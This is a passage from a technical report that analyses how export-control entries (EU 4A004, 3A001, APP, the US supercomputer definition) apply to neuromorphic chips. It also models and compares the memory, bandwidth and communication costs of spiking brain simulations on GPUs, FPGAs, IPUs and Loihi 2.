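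The deletion helps NorthPole more than BrainScaleS-2, because NorthPole plainly met the old description and does not meet the definition of a neural computer. A chip with learning circuits, such as BrainScaleS-2, may still be a "specially designed" component of a neural computer, even without its own entry.

### European and British lists

SpiNNaker2's makers, in Dresden and Manchester, have to consider European and British law before American law. (US rules can also apply to a foreign machine, for example if it contains enough controlled American parts.)

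The EU lists neural computers under the same number, 4A004, and in the same Wassenaar wording. Neither of the two EU summaries lists a change to this entry. The arguments about hardware and software therefore apply in Dresden too, and SpiNNaker2 probably does not count as a neural computer there either.

The chip entry, 3A001.a.9, is a bigger problem for SpiNNaker2. If it still covers neural-network integrated circuits in the EU, it would probably cover SpiNNaker2, which was built for both spiking and conventional AI networks. The old wording does not mention learning, so it does not matter whether the chip learns in software. A German exporter could then need authorisation for a chip with a TPP of 50, while an American exporter of a similar chip would not.

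The destinations also differ. An EU exporter needs authorisation to send a listed item to any country outside the Union, but for most items a general authorisation covers close partners such as Switzerland, Japan and the United States. A Dresden laboratory would need an individual licence to send boards to Shanghai, but usually not to Zurich.

The 2025 update also added controls that look like counterparts of recent American ones. Quantum computers have a new EU entry, 4A506, where the US entry is 4A906. A new paragraph, 3A501.a.16, covers certain integrated circuits, and 4A507 covers computers that contain them. The United States pairs 3A090 with 4A090 in the same way, so the new EU chip paragraph may well be a performance test for AI chips, though the summary does not give its limits. Also new is 3A502.i, which covers equipment containing some user-configurable logic devices, so laboratories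 that build FPGA simulators in Europe may need to check it.

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) contains a dual-use list, which keeps the EU's "Annex I" name and category numbers, and a separate national list. A British exporter would look for neural computers in Category 4 of the dual-use list, then check the national list for anything Britain has added.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

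Entry 4A003.b covers a conventional digital computer if the machine as a whole has an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* describes APP as an adjusted peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, which lets a program handle very large and very small values together.

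The formula is a weighted sum over the machine's processors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

Each R is the peak 64-bit rate of one processor, in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. A machine with 100 vector processors that each perform one trillion operations per second has an APP of 90 and falls under the entry. The same number of non-vector processors at that speed would give an APP of 30, which is too low for the entry to apply.

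APP replaced Composite Theoretical Performance in 2006. The older measure no longer separated specialised supercomputers from clusters of ordinary processors, which had become fast and cheap. Regulators wanted a measure that tracked scientific computing more closely and kept business machines outside the controls.

The change matters for neuromorphic hardware because the old formula counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. It multiplied the rate by 1/3 + L/96, where L is the number of bits, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and an 8-bit operation counted for about 0.42. Loihi 2's integer multiplications would have given it a substantial score under that formula, but APP does not count them.

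The same is true of the other machines. SpiNNaker2's cores handle 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are too short to count. NorthPole works with integers of 8 bits or fewer. BrainScaleS's neurons are analog, and APP applies only to "digital computers". The ordinary processors that manage a large spiking machine would count, but a thousand of them, each performing 50 billion 64-bit operations per second, would add only 15 to its APP.

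Even Cerebras's WSE-3, with an advertised TPP of 2 million, has an APP of about zero because its cores work with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. APP is therefore a poor measure of much modern AI hardware too, which helps explain why BIS needed a different measure for 3A090.

The APP threshold has also risen as computers have become faster. Wassenaar's members raised it from 29 to 70 in December 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted that year's decisions in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). By contrast, BIS has kept the upper threshold in 3A090 at 4,800 since 2022, even as chips have improved.

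### The definition of a supercomputer

The other whole-machine measure applies to items intended for supercomputers. The October 2022 Federal Register notice that introduced 3A090 also expanded this measure. An exporter who knows that an item will go into a supercomputer in China generally needs a licence, even if the item would not otherwise require one.

BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can theoretically perform at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64 bits) or 200 in single precision (32 bits), within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. With racks 6.5 feet high, that volume covers 6,400 square feet of floor, about the area of two tennis courts. The volume limit excludes computers scattered around a city or a company.

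This definition includes 32-bit numbers, so SpiNNaker2 gets a score. If each ARM core completes one 32-bit MAC per cycle, a chip performs 91 billion operations per second. The Dresden machine, with about 35,000 chips, would reach 3.2 petaflops, or 1.6 per cent of the threshold. That is an upper estimate, because the cores probably need more than one cycle per MAC.

A larger machine of the same type would still not qualify. If a rack measures 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, the permitted volume holds 400 racks, with no space between them for maintenance. The Dresden machine fills eight racks, so 400 would reach about 160 petaflops.

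Loihi 2 also scores zero here because its neural cores use integers. Ten Hala Points would perform 200 petaops at Intel's advertised rate, but these are 8-bit integer operations, not floating-point operations.

Brain simulations on GPUs are more likely to meet the supercomputer definition. The roughly human-scale model used 14,000 GPUs. A cluster of that size reaches 200 petaflops if each GPU performs 14.3 trillion single-precision operations per second, and current data-centre GPUs are faster than that. If the cluster also fits within the permitted volume, it counts as a supercomputer, whatever its owners use it for. A spiking machine with the same number of neurons probably would not.

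Spiking chips can still come under the supercomputer control if someone attaches them to a conventional supercomputer. Suppose a Chinese computing centre orders a rack of Loihi 2 boards to run alongside its 100-petaflop machine. The boards add nothing to the machine's score, but the sale needs a licence if the exporter knows they will become part of the machine. A separate university laboratory could order the same boards without triggering this control, but its supplier would still have to determine whether Loihi 2 is a neural computer.

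## What a spiking simulation demands of arithmetic, memory and interconnect

Export regulators rate processors and supercomputers mainly by arithmetic performance. A brain simulation also has to store its synapses, fetch them when spikes arrive, and carry spikes between chips, and any of these can limit its size or speed. A few formulas are enough to estimate which one is the limit, because the demands usually differ by a factor of ten or more.

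### The cost model

A simulator updates every neuron at every time step but handles a synapse only when a spike crosses it. Let N be the number of neurons, K the average number of synapses per neuron, r the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and Δt the time step in seconds. One simulated second takes N / Δt neuron updates and N · K · r synaptic events. For the cortical microcircuit, with 3.2 spikes per neuron per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that comes to 772 million updates and 958 million events.

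*Breaking the millisecond barrier on SpiNNaker* describes how a core holds back each weight until its delay has passed. After fetching a spike's synapses from external memory, the core adds each weight to a slot in the target neuron's "ring buffer", which has one slot for every time step of possible delay. The core chooses the slot using the synapse's delay. When the simulation reaches a slot's time step, the neuron update reads the slot, and the core can then reuse it.

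The costs also depend on a, the operations in one neuron update; s, the bytes that a processor reads and writes for that update; m, the bytes that describe one synapse; P, the number of processors; and d, the shortest delay between neurons on different processors. For one simulated second:

Operations = a · N / Δt + 2 · N · K · r

Bytes moved = s · N / Δt + m · N · K · r

Bytes stored = m · N · K, plus neuron states, ring buffers and indexes

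Messages = P · (P − 1) / d

The 2 in the first formula counts one addition to find the slot and one to add the weight. The second formula omits ring-buffer traffic, which adds about 8 bytes per event if the buffers are in external memory. The last formula assumes that every processor sends one message to every other at each exchange.

Operation counts alone don't show which part of the microcircuit simulation takes longest. If a neuron update takes about 10 operations, the microcircuit needs 7.7 billion operations per simulated second for its neurons and 1.9 billion for its synapses. Yet when Schöfmann and colleagues timed the phases on Graphcore's chips, neuron updates took the least time and spike delivery the most. The neuron states fill only about a megabyte, and a core goes through them in the same order at every step, two neurons at a time. Spike delivery has scattered targets, so each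 thread has to add one weight at a time.

### How many bytes a synapse takes

Schöfmann and colleagues store each synapse in 7 bytes: 4 for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the number of the target neuron. In their fastest configuration, a core updates about 14 neurons and stores about 54,000 synapses, most of which lead to neurons on other cores. The synapses take up 380 kilobytes, a table for finding the right ones adds 72, and the ring buffers add 54. The total, about 9 bytes per synapse, fills four-fifths of the core's memory.

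Larger networks tend to need more memory per synapse, partly because a 2-byte number can distinguish only 65,536 targets. In 2014, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* reported a simulation with 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, the only machine with enough memory for it. The 1.3 petabytes available come to 117 bytes per synapse, although the program may not have used all of them.

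Programmers have since become more economical with memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its memory footprint requires at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2,650 terabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse, again including any unused space. Eight bytes per synapse is therefore a reasonable figure for a lean design but an optimistic one for existing software.

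### Operations per byte

Delivering a spike takes about two operations for every 8 bytes fetched from memory, an arithmetic intensity of about 0.25 operations per byte.

The standard way to compare this with a chip is the roofline model, which Cremonesi, Hager and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations*, credit to a 2009 paper by Williams and colleagues. It gives an upper limit on speed:

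Attainable operations per second = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The limit on performance rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic rate. An H100 peaks at 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With an assumed memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, a program must perform 295 operations per byte to reach that peak. Spike delivery performs 0.25 operations per byte, so it can reach at most 0.84 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the peak.

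AI training performs far more operations per byte because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip needs to move only about 6n² bytes if it keeps reused numbers in nearby memory, which gives n/3 operations per byte. For matrices with 4,096 rows, that is nearly 1,400. Synaptic weights don't get this reuse, because the processor adds a weight once and may not need it again for a second.

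A machine with less arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth wastes less of that capacity. A LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion 64-bit operations per second and read about 8 terabytes per second from its fast memory, so a program must perform about 15 operations per byte to reach the node's peak. Spike delivery could reach 1.7 per cent of that peak. The whole-brain run sustained about 1.1 per cent of the combined peak of its 18,432 nodes, although that figure also includes the neuron updates.

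The roofline assumes that every byte fetched is useful, but delivering spikes often doesn't use them all. Processors typically read memory in blocks of around 64 bytes. If a list contains dozens of synapses, nearly all of each block is useful, but if the processor needs a single 8-byte synapse, it still moves the whole block. For a more elaborate type of synapse, Cremonesi and colleagues estimated that delivering a spike moves 220 bytes if the active synapses are adjacent in memory and 1,740 if they are scattered at random.

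Spreading a network over more processors makes this worse, because each processor then holds fewer of any given neuron's targets. Prefetching, or loading data before the program needs it, helps only a little. Feng and colleagues gained speed by prefetching the next synapse on the list, but lost some of the gain when they fetched further ahead, because many of those synapses were inactive.

### A human-scale example

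Suppose that a network has 10^14 synapses, each taking up 8 bytes, and that its neurons fire once per second on average. It runs in real time on H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Counting only the synapses, the simulation needs:

- 2 × 10^14 operations per second, about a fifth of what one H100 can perform
- 8 × 10^14 bytes per second, the memory bandwidth of about 240 H100s
- 800 terabytes of storage, the memory of 10,000 H100s

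Memory capacity is therefore the first limit, followed by bandwidth and then arithmetic. A laboratory that bought 10,000 H100s to hold the synapses would use about 2 per cent of their bandwidth and 0.002 per cent of their peak arithmetic throughput to deliver spikes.

Neuron updates narrow these gaps. With 86 billion neurons, steps of 0.1 milliseconds and 10 operations per update, they need 8.6 × 10^15 operations per second, over 40 times as many as the synapses need. At peak speed, this would still take only nine H100s. The actual number would be higher, perhaps above a hundred, because a GPU reaches its peak only when multiplying matrices.

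The neurons could also use far more bandwidth than the synapses. If the GPUs read and write 16 bytes of external memory for each neuron update, the total is 1.4 × 10^16 bytes per second, or the memory bandwidth of about 4,100 H100s. Advancing each neuron several time steps before moving to the next neuron can reduce this traffic, as can using longer steps. Keeping the neurons' states in on-chip memory would avoid most of it, but the states of 8.6 million neurons per GPU might not fit.

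The table shows how many H100s each resource would require if one assumption changed at a time. All rows except the last count only the synapses.

| Case | Storage | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10,000 | 240 | 0.2 |
| 3.2 spikes per second, as in the microcircuit | 10,000 | 760 | 0.6 |
| 10^15 synapses | 100,000 | 2,400 | 2 |
| A separate 64-byte block for each synapse | 10,000 | 1,900 | 0.2 |
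| 100 times faster than biology | 10,000 | 24,000 | 20 |
| Neuron updates included | 10,000 | 4,300 | 9 |

Both synapse counts are plausible. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* gives a figure of 10,000 to 100,000 synapses per neuron in the human cortex. For the 16 billion cortical neurons in Feng and colleagues' model, that is 1.6 × 10^14 to 1.6 × 10^15 synapses, excluding the rest of the brain.

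The number of synapses does not affect which resource runs out first, because storage, bandwidth and arithmetic all grow with it. A higher firing rate or a faster simulation raises traffic but not storage, so bandwidth becomes more likely to run out first. An H100 can read its whole memory about 42 times per second. Bandwidth is therefore a tighter limit than capacity when the firing rate in spikes per second, multiplied by the speed-up over biology, exceeds 42. At one spike per second, this happens above 42 times biological speed, and at the microcircuit's rate it happens at a speed-up of 13. If every synapse needs its own 64-byte block, or if the neuron states stay in external memory, a speed-up of about two to five is enough.

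Learning adds memory traffic because the processor must write changed weights back to memory. Under many learning rules, it must also revisit a neuron's incoming synapses when that neuron fires.

### How often chips must exchange spikes

Formulas for a single chip leave out the time it spends waiting for other chips. If the shortest delay between neurons on different chips is 0.1 milliseconds, the chips must exchange spikes at least 10,000 times per simulated second. Each round of computing and communication must then finish within 100 microseconds for the simulation to run in real time, or within one microsecond for it to run at 100 times the speed of biology, a goal that Schöfmann and colleagues attribute to the modelling community.

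On LineShine, even a single hop across the network takes 1.07 microseconds, and a faster processor or wider link would not shorten that delay. Light travels only about 200 metres per microsecond in glass fibre, so a machine that fills a large hall could not finish an exchange in time even with switches that added no delay.

The number of messages is another problem. In the human-scale example, if all 10,000 GPUs send messages directly to one another every 0.1 milliseconds, they send 10^12 messages per simulated second. To run in real time, each GPU would have to send one every 10 nanoseconds. The messages would also be small. A GPU with 8.6 million neurons produces about 860 spikes between exchanges, and if the wiring is random, each spike has targets on about a ninth of the other GPUs. An average message would therefore contain fewer than 100 spikes, or less than 400 bytes. Feng and colleagues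 measured a similar average, 357 bytes, in their whole-brain run, though they divided the network among far more processes. They note that network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes.

Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, used a mathematical model of an Intel-based cluster to predict which part of the hardware would limit different simulations. On large clusters, the main limit was network latency for every type of neuron they considered, and network bandwidth was never the main limit. On small clusters, a tenfold increase in memory bandwidth helped more than a tenfold cut in latency. Higher firing rates made memory more limiting relative to latency, because they create more synaptic events without requiring more frequent exchanges.

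Programmers can use the brain's delays to hide some of the latency. In Feng and colleagues' network, the shortest delay is one time step, but the average is about 76. Their program sends urgent spikes first and uses the remaining time to send the others before they are due. It also passes messages through intermediate processes, which combine those heading the same way into larger packets.

If a laboratory placed neurons so that every connection with a delay below 2 milliseconds stayed within one chip, the chips would need to exchange spikes only 500 times per simulated second. That would leave 20 microseconds per exchange at 100 times the speed of biology. This could work for distant brain regions joined by long fibres, but not for the microcircuit, because its random wiring gives no natural place to divide it.

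### Neurons with more detail

Arithmetic matters more in Hodgkin–Huxley models that divide each neuron into many compartments. At every step, the simulator must calculate the currents through each compartment's ion channels, solve equations that link neighbouring compartments, and update the state of every channel. Many of these models also use conductance-based synapses, whose effect depends on the target's voltage. The simulator must update these synapses at every step, even if no spike has arrived.

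Cremonesi and colleagues examined this work one program loop at a time. A typical loop for the current through one type of channel performs about six additions and multiplications while moving 136 bytes. Its arithmetic intensity is even lower than that of spike delivery, and memory clearly limits it. A loop that updates a channel's state moves about 90 bytes but evaluates three exponential functions and performs eight divisions, which take much longer than additions. On an older Intel processor, arithmetic limited this second loop even with all ten cores running. On a newer processor with wider arithmetic units, memory bandwidth could become the limit. Spike delivery rarely took more than a tenth of the total time.

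Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, can still be the main limit on a Hodgkin–Huxley model. For a detailed reconstruction of rat cortex on a single processor, Cremonesi and Schürmann attributed about 60 per cent of the running time to memory bandwidth and the rest to arithmetic and transfers between on-chip memories.

More detailed neuron models demand more of the hardware. Simulating one of the detailed neurons for a millisecond moves 59 megabytes of data, compared with 8 kilobytes for a simple integrate-and-fire neuron. The later version of the analysis, *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, predicts that one processor limited by its memory bandwidth could run about 16,000 simple neurons in real time, or 790 with conductance-based synapses, but fewer than two of the detailed ones.

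### Recomputing connections

A simulator can also replace storage with arithmetic. If a modeller draws connections at random from a formula, the program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from the same random seed whenever that neuron fires. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich used this method to simulate 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors. Storing the synapses at 8 bytes each would have taken 8,000 terabytes. Simulating one second took 50 days, or about 350 clock cycles per synapse, and arithmetic was almost certainly the main limit.

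Faster hardware makes it more attractive to regenerate synapses instead of storing them. In a test on part of their model, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original by regenerating synapses and compressing the index, with little effect on running time. The same saving would reduce the human-scale example from 10,000 H100s to about 2,200. If regeneration took 50 operations per synaptic event, it would need 5 × 10^15 operations per second, or about five H100s at peak speed, so memory would still determine how many chips were needed. *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* reports, however, that storing connections was considerably faster in a densely connected network.

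Regeneration is of little use for brain emulation, because a particular brain's wiring comes from a scan and no short formula reproduces it. A program also cannot regenerate a weight that learning has changed unless it has stored the change.

### Levels of emulation

How much detail an emulation needs affects which resource limits it. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from high-level models of thought down to quantum mechanics. Integrate-and-fire networks are at level 4. Level 5 adds ion channels and compartments, level 6 adds chemical concentrations in each compartment, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. Level 10 tracks individual molecules.

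The table gives the roadmap's estimates for simulating a human brain in real time, converted into H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and capable of 988 trillion operations per second.

| Level | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | H100s for storage | H100s for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 8,000 | 10^18 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10^22 | 125,000 | 10 million |
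| 6, metabolism | 10^6 | 10^25 | 12.5 million | 10 billion |
| 7, proteins | 10^7 | 10^26 | 125 million | 100 billion |
| 10, single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 4 × 10^15 | 10^28 |

From level 4 to level 5, the storage requirement grows by only a quarter, but the arithmetic requirement grows 10,000-fold, because the roadmap assumes that level 5 needs 1,000 operations for each of 10^15 compartments, 10,000 times per second.

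At level 5, memory bandwidth can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. The roadmap allows 10 bytes of state per compartment, so a simulator that reads all of it from external memory performs 100 operations per byte, a third of what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units fully used. Bandwidth would then require 30 million H100s, three times as many as arithmetic. At level 6, the simulator performs 1,000 operations per byte, and arithmetic becomes the limit. These figures depend heavily on the roadmap's assumption of one byte per state variable. The simulator that Cremonesi and colleagues studied uses eight, which would make bandwidth a tighter limit at both levels.

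The level 4 estimate is high for a different reason. It assumes that a simulator processes every synapse 1,000 times per second, whether or not a spike arrives. (At the listed 10 operations per synapse, the product is 10^19, not the roadmap's 10^18.) If each of the same 10^15 synapses receives one spike per second, an event-driven simulator needs only 2 × 10^15 operations per second to deliver the spikes. The roadmap describes processing speed as a more serious problem than storage, but by the event-driven count, storage is the greater problem for a spiking network at real-time speed.

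Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, which covers levels 3 to 9. Most participants at the roadmap's workshop expected emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. John Fiala, who proposed the scale of levels, thought level 4 might capture what distinguishes one brain from another, but that an emulation would probably need level 6 or finer to reproduce all the effects of ion channels and chemical signals. If level 4 is enough, a laboratory mainly needs memory, and most of its GPUs' arithmetic capacity will go unused. Running a level 6 emulation in real time would take the arithmetic capacity of billions of H100s.

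## What measured simulations show about the bottleneck

According to the cost model, a simulation of simple spiking neurons should leave nearly all of a machine's arithmetic capacity unused. Memory capacity should limit the size of the network, and memory bandwidth and message delays should limit its speed. Neuroscientists have published enough timings to check these predictions, though most are for the same network.

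Simulation studies usually report a real-time factor, which is computing time divided by simulated time. At a factor of 2, one second of brain activity takes two seconds to compute. At a factor below 1, the simulation runs faster than real time.

### One network on many machines

That network is the cortical microcircuit, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. Van Albada and colleagues describe it in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* as the smallest network that has both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that two neurons connect. When the network first appeared, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. Senk, Kurth and colleagues collected later results in *Constructive community race* (2025), and the table adds the 2026 record from Schöfmann and colleagues. NEST is a general-purpose simulator for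 ordinary processors, NEST GPU is its counterpart for graphics processors (GPUs), and GeNN generates simulation code for GPUs. IBM's INC-3000 and neuroAIx are clusters of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs).

| Machine | Simulator | Real-time factor | Estimated peak (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 SpiNNaker boards | SpiNNaker software | 20 | 1.9 | 0.03% |
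| 12 nodes, 24 Intel processors | NEST | 2.5 | 12 | 0.03% |
| Nvidia V100 | GeNN | 1.8 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | NEST GPU | 1.06 | 13 | 0.07% |
| 12 SpiNNaker boards | SpiNNaker software | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.3% |
| Nvidia Titan RTX | GeNN | 0.70 | 16 | 0.08% |
| 1 node, 2 AMD processors | NEST | 0.67 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 2 nodes, 4 AMD processors | NEST | 0.53 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | NEST GPU | 0.39 | 83 | 0.03% |
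| Nvidia RTX 4090 | GeNN | 0.27 | 83 | 0.04% |
| INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | CsNN | 0.25 | 310 | 0.01% |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | neuroAIx | 0.05 | 130 | 0.15% |
| 4 Graphcore IPUs | custom code | 0.044 | 22 | 1% |

The last two columns are estimates. The peaks assume typical specifications: 64-bit arithmetic for NEST, 32-bit for the GPUs, and 500 MHz for the FPGAs' built-in multipliers. The IPU peak excludes the chip's matrix-multiplication hardware. The share compares each peak with the microcircuit's 9.6 billion operations per simulated second, a count that omits the random background input some simulators generate. Even if the count is ten times too low, only the IPUs would be using as much as a tenth of their arithmetic capacity.

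Peak arithmetic is also a poor guide to which machine is faster. An RTX 4090 has about 20 times the peak of the single AMD node but ran the network only 2.5 times as fast. Twelve boards of old SpiNNaker chips ran it faster than the V100, despite having about a quarter of the V100's peak. neuroAIx ran five times as fast as the INC-3000 with a tenth as many FPGAs, though the two clusters use different FPGA models from the same 28-nanometre generation.

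Senk and colleagues find that the real-time factor among CPUs and GPUs has fallen roughly with the square of the process size, as one would expect if speed grew with the number of transistors on a chip. Newer GPUs also have higher peak arithmetic performance and tend to be faster. This is one pattern that suggests peak arithmetic matters, but newer chips usually improve in several ways at once. Experiments that change one thing at a time are therefore more useful than comparisons across generations, which can't show which improvement mattered.

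### Where the time goes

SpiNNaker provides one such experiment, because its speed rose twentyfold without a new chip. According to Rhodes and colleagues in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, each core in the first run simulated 80 neurons and had 400,000 clock cycles, or 2 milliseconds, to complete each time step of 0.1 milliseconds. A core had only about 100 weights to add per step on average, but the 2 milliseconds had to be enough for the busiest core in the busiest step, or the machine would have fallen behind.

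Rhodes and colleagues reached real time by dividing the processing of incoming spikes among several cores. They also changed the neurons' starting voltages, because the original ones put many neurons above threshold and caused a burst of spikes in the first step. Since they used twice as many boards, the reorganisation accounts for roughly a tenfold speedup.

On ordinary processors, adding machines speeds up the simulation only modestly. NEST ran the microcircuit at a real-time factor of 4.6 on three Intel nodes and 2.5 on twelve, so four times the arithmetic capacity gave less than twice the speed. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), Kurth and colleagues ran it faster than real time on a single AMD node, but a second node made the simulation only 26 per cent faster. Extra processors shorten the computing but not the exchange of spikes, which the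 microcircuit requires at every step.

Within one machine, the von Neumann bottleneck slows spike delivery. Processors and memory are separate, so a core often waits for data. Pronold and colleagues addressed this in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) by sorting in parallel and reorganising the simulation code. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, delivery still takes a significant part of the time on conventional hardware, even with such improvements and careful data layouts.

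A single GPU provides a cleaner test of the bandwidth estimate because there are no delays from waiting for other machines. At 8 bytes per synapse and 16 per neuron update, the microcircuit moves about 20 gigabytes per simulated second. An RTX 4090 can read about a terabyte per second, so bandwidth alone would allow 50 times real time, but GeNN ran at only 3.7 times real time. If every synapse required its own 64-byte block, the limit would be about 14 times real time, still far above the measured speed.

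The bandwidth formula is too optimistic here, partly because it leaves out the time a GPU takes to launch kernels, the small programs it runs in series to carry out each time step. Each launch takes a fixed minimum time, and GeNN launches four kernels per step for this network. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 microseconds per launch on an Nvidia DGX-1 system. If the RTX 4090 is similar, launches take up at least 10 of the 27 microseconds it spends on a step. Doubling the GPU's arithmetic speed or bandwidth would not shorten them.

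The IPU record of 22.7 times real time is the clearest evidence. Each access to a core's own memory takes six clock cycles, whether the data are scattered or in order. At the record speed, a time step lasts 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 cycles, and the average thread adds fewer than three weights in that time. But all threads must finish before the next stage can begin, and the group estimates that the busiest of the 35,328 threads has about 18 weights to add.

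Schöfmann and colleagues then doubled the number of IPUs from four to eight, which also doubled the peak arithmetic, memory and memory bandwidth, but the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time. The microcircuit needs so little computation that the longer communication paths added more time than the extra cores saved. No one could have predicted this slowdown from a rating that simply adds up what the chips can do.

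### Trading memory for arithmetic

The INC-3000 regenerates its synapses from random seeds, building on procedural connectivity, Knight and Nowotny's version of this method for GPUs. The neuroAIx design instead keeps synapses in external memory and focuses on fetching them early and routing spikes through as few intermediate chips as possible.

neuroAIx was much faster, so regeneration does not look necessary for speed at this size, though the comparison is loose because the two clusters differ in many other ways. By 2024, Lindqvist and Podobas had run the microcircuit at a factor of 0.79 on a single, newer FPGA. The INC-3000's 345 chips were only about three times as fast as that one chip.

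Schöfmann and colleagues describe procedural connectivity as competitive in speed for larger networks with fixed synapses. They did not use it because they wanted to follow the benchmark's full specification and keep memory demands comparable across machines.

### Networks that do not fit

The microcircuit is too small to show the limit on memory capacity. At 8 bytes per synapse it needs 2.4 gigabytes, less than the memory of an ordinary phone. Van Albada and colleagues explain that beyond this size, memory needs grow almost in proportion to the size of the network, because the number of synapses per neuron rises only a little.

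Memory soon becomes a limit for the fastest machines. An IPU has about 0.9 gigabytes of on-chip memory, and the next benchmark networks have at least ten times as many neurons as the microcircuit. GPUs have more memory, but Golosio and colleagues ran out of it with a network of a million neurons with 10,000 connections each (*Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*, 2023). At 8 bytes per synapse, that network would take up 80 gigabytes.

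Researchers disagree about whether larger networks are otherwise easier to simulate. Kurth and colleagues regard the microcircuit as an upper bound on difficulty, since larger networks are less densely connected and so easier to simulate relative to their size. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that sparse connections scatter the memory accesses, because each spike has few targets on any one processor. Both can be right, because the work per neuron hardly grows in larger networks, but a conventional processor does that work less efficiently.

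One BrainScaleS analog wafer ran a reduced version of the microcircuit 10,000 times faster than biology, over 400 times the speed of the IPUs, with a total processing performance (TPP) close to zero. But the wafer has only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the full microcircuit needs. The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so the full microcircuit would require more than 2,000 chips.

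### The fruit fly brain on Loihi 2

The microcircuit's wiring is random and fairly even, unlike a real brain's. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, by a group at Sandia National Laboratories, tests what that difference means for neuromorphic hardware. The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The group merged synapses that link the same pair of neurons, which left 15 million connections. Most neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356.

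By neuron count, the whole brain should fit on a single Loihi 2 chip with plenty of room to spare. It needed twelve. Each chip in the experiment had 120 usable cores, and each core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. The group tried two ways to pack the connections:

- In the first version, a firing neuron sends one message to each core that contains any of its targets, and the core looks up the individual connections. This keeps traffic low, but every connection takes up memory on the receiving core. Some neurons had too many inputs to fit on any core, so the group had to cap the number at 4,096. The network filled 20 chips.
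- In the second version, inputs that have the same effect on a neuron share one memory entry. The group had limited the weights to 9 bits, so no neuron could need more than 512 different entries, and in practice none needed more than 165. The full wiring fitted on 12 chips, but a firing neuron must now send a separate message for every connection.

If the memory use figures refer to the 128 kilobytes per core, the first version took about 16 bytes per connection and the second about 7, including routing tables and buffers, so the estimate of 8 bytes per synapse was reasonable. But total memory did not determine the number of chips. The second version left 44 per cent of the memory empty because a limit on the size of the programs that route outgoing spikes stopped the group from adding more neurons to each core. Sharing entries works only while the weights stay fixed, so simulating a fly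 that learns would need more memory.

The group measured the second version's speed at several levels of activity and compared it with Brian 2, a widely used simulator for conventional processors. In the taste experiment, the group stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and most of the brain stayed silent. The table gives real-time factors.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Loihi 2, steps of 0.1 ms | Loihi 2, steps of 1 ms | Brian 2, conventional processor |
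|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (taste experiment) | 0.054 | 0.012 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 14.0 |

The pattern matches the cost model's division into neuron updates and synaptic events. When the simulated neurons rarely spike, updating them takes most of the run time, and using a tenth as many time steps makes the simulation four times as fast. At 40 spikes per second, the same change cuts run time by only 17 per cent, because run time then depends mainly on how many spikes the chips deliver.

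The advertised arithmetic rate has almost no bearing on these speeds. At 40 spikes per second, each chip delivered about 9 million synaptic events per second of computing time. Intel's figure for Hala Point works out to 330 billion synapses per chip per second, nearly 40,000 times as many. Each event in this version requires its own message, so spike routing probably limits the speed and leaves the synapse circuits idle.

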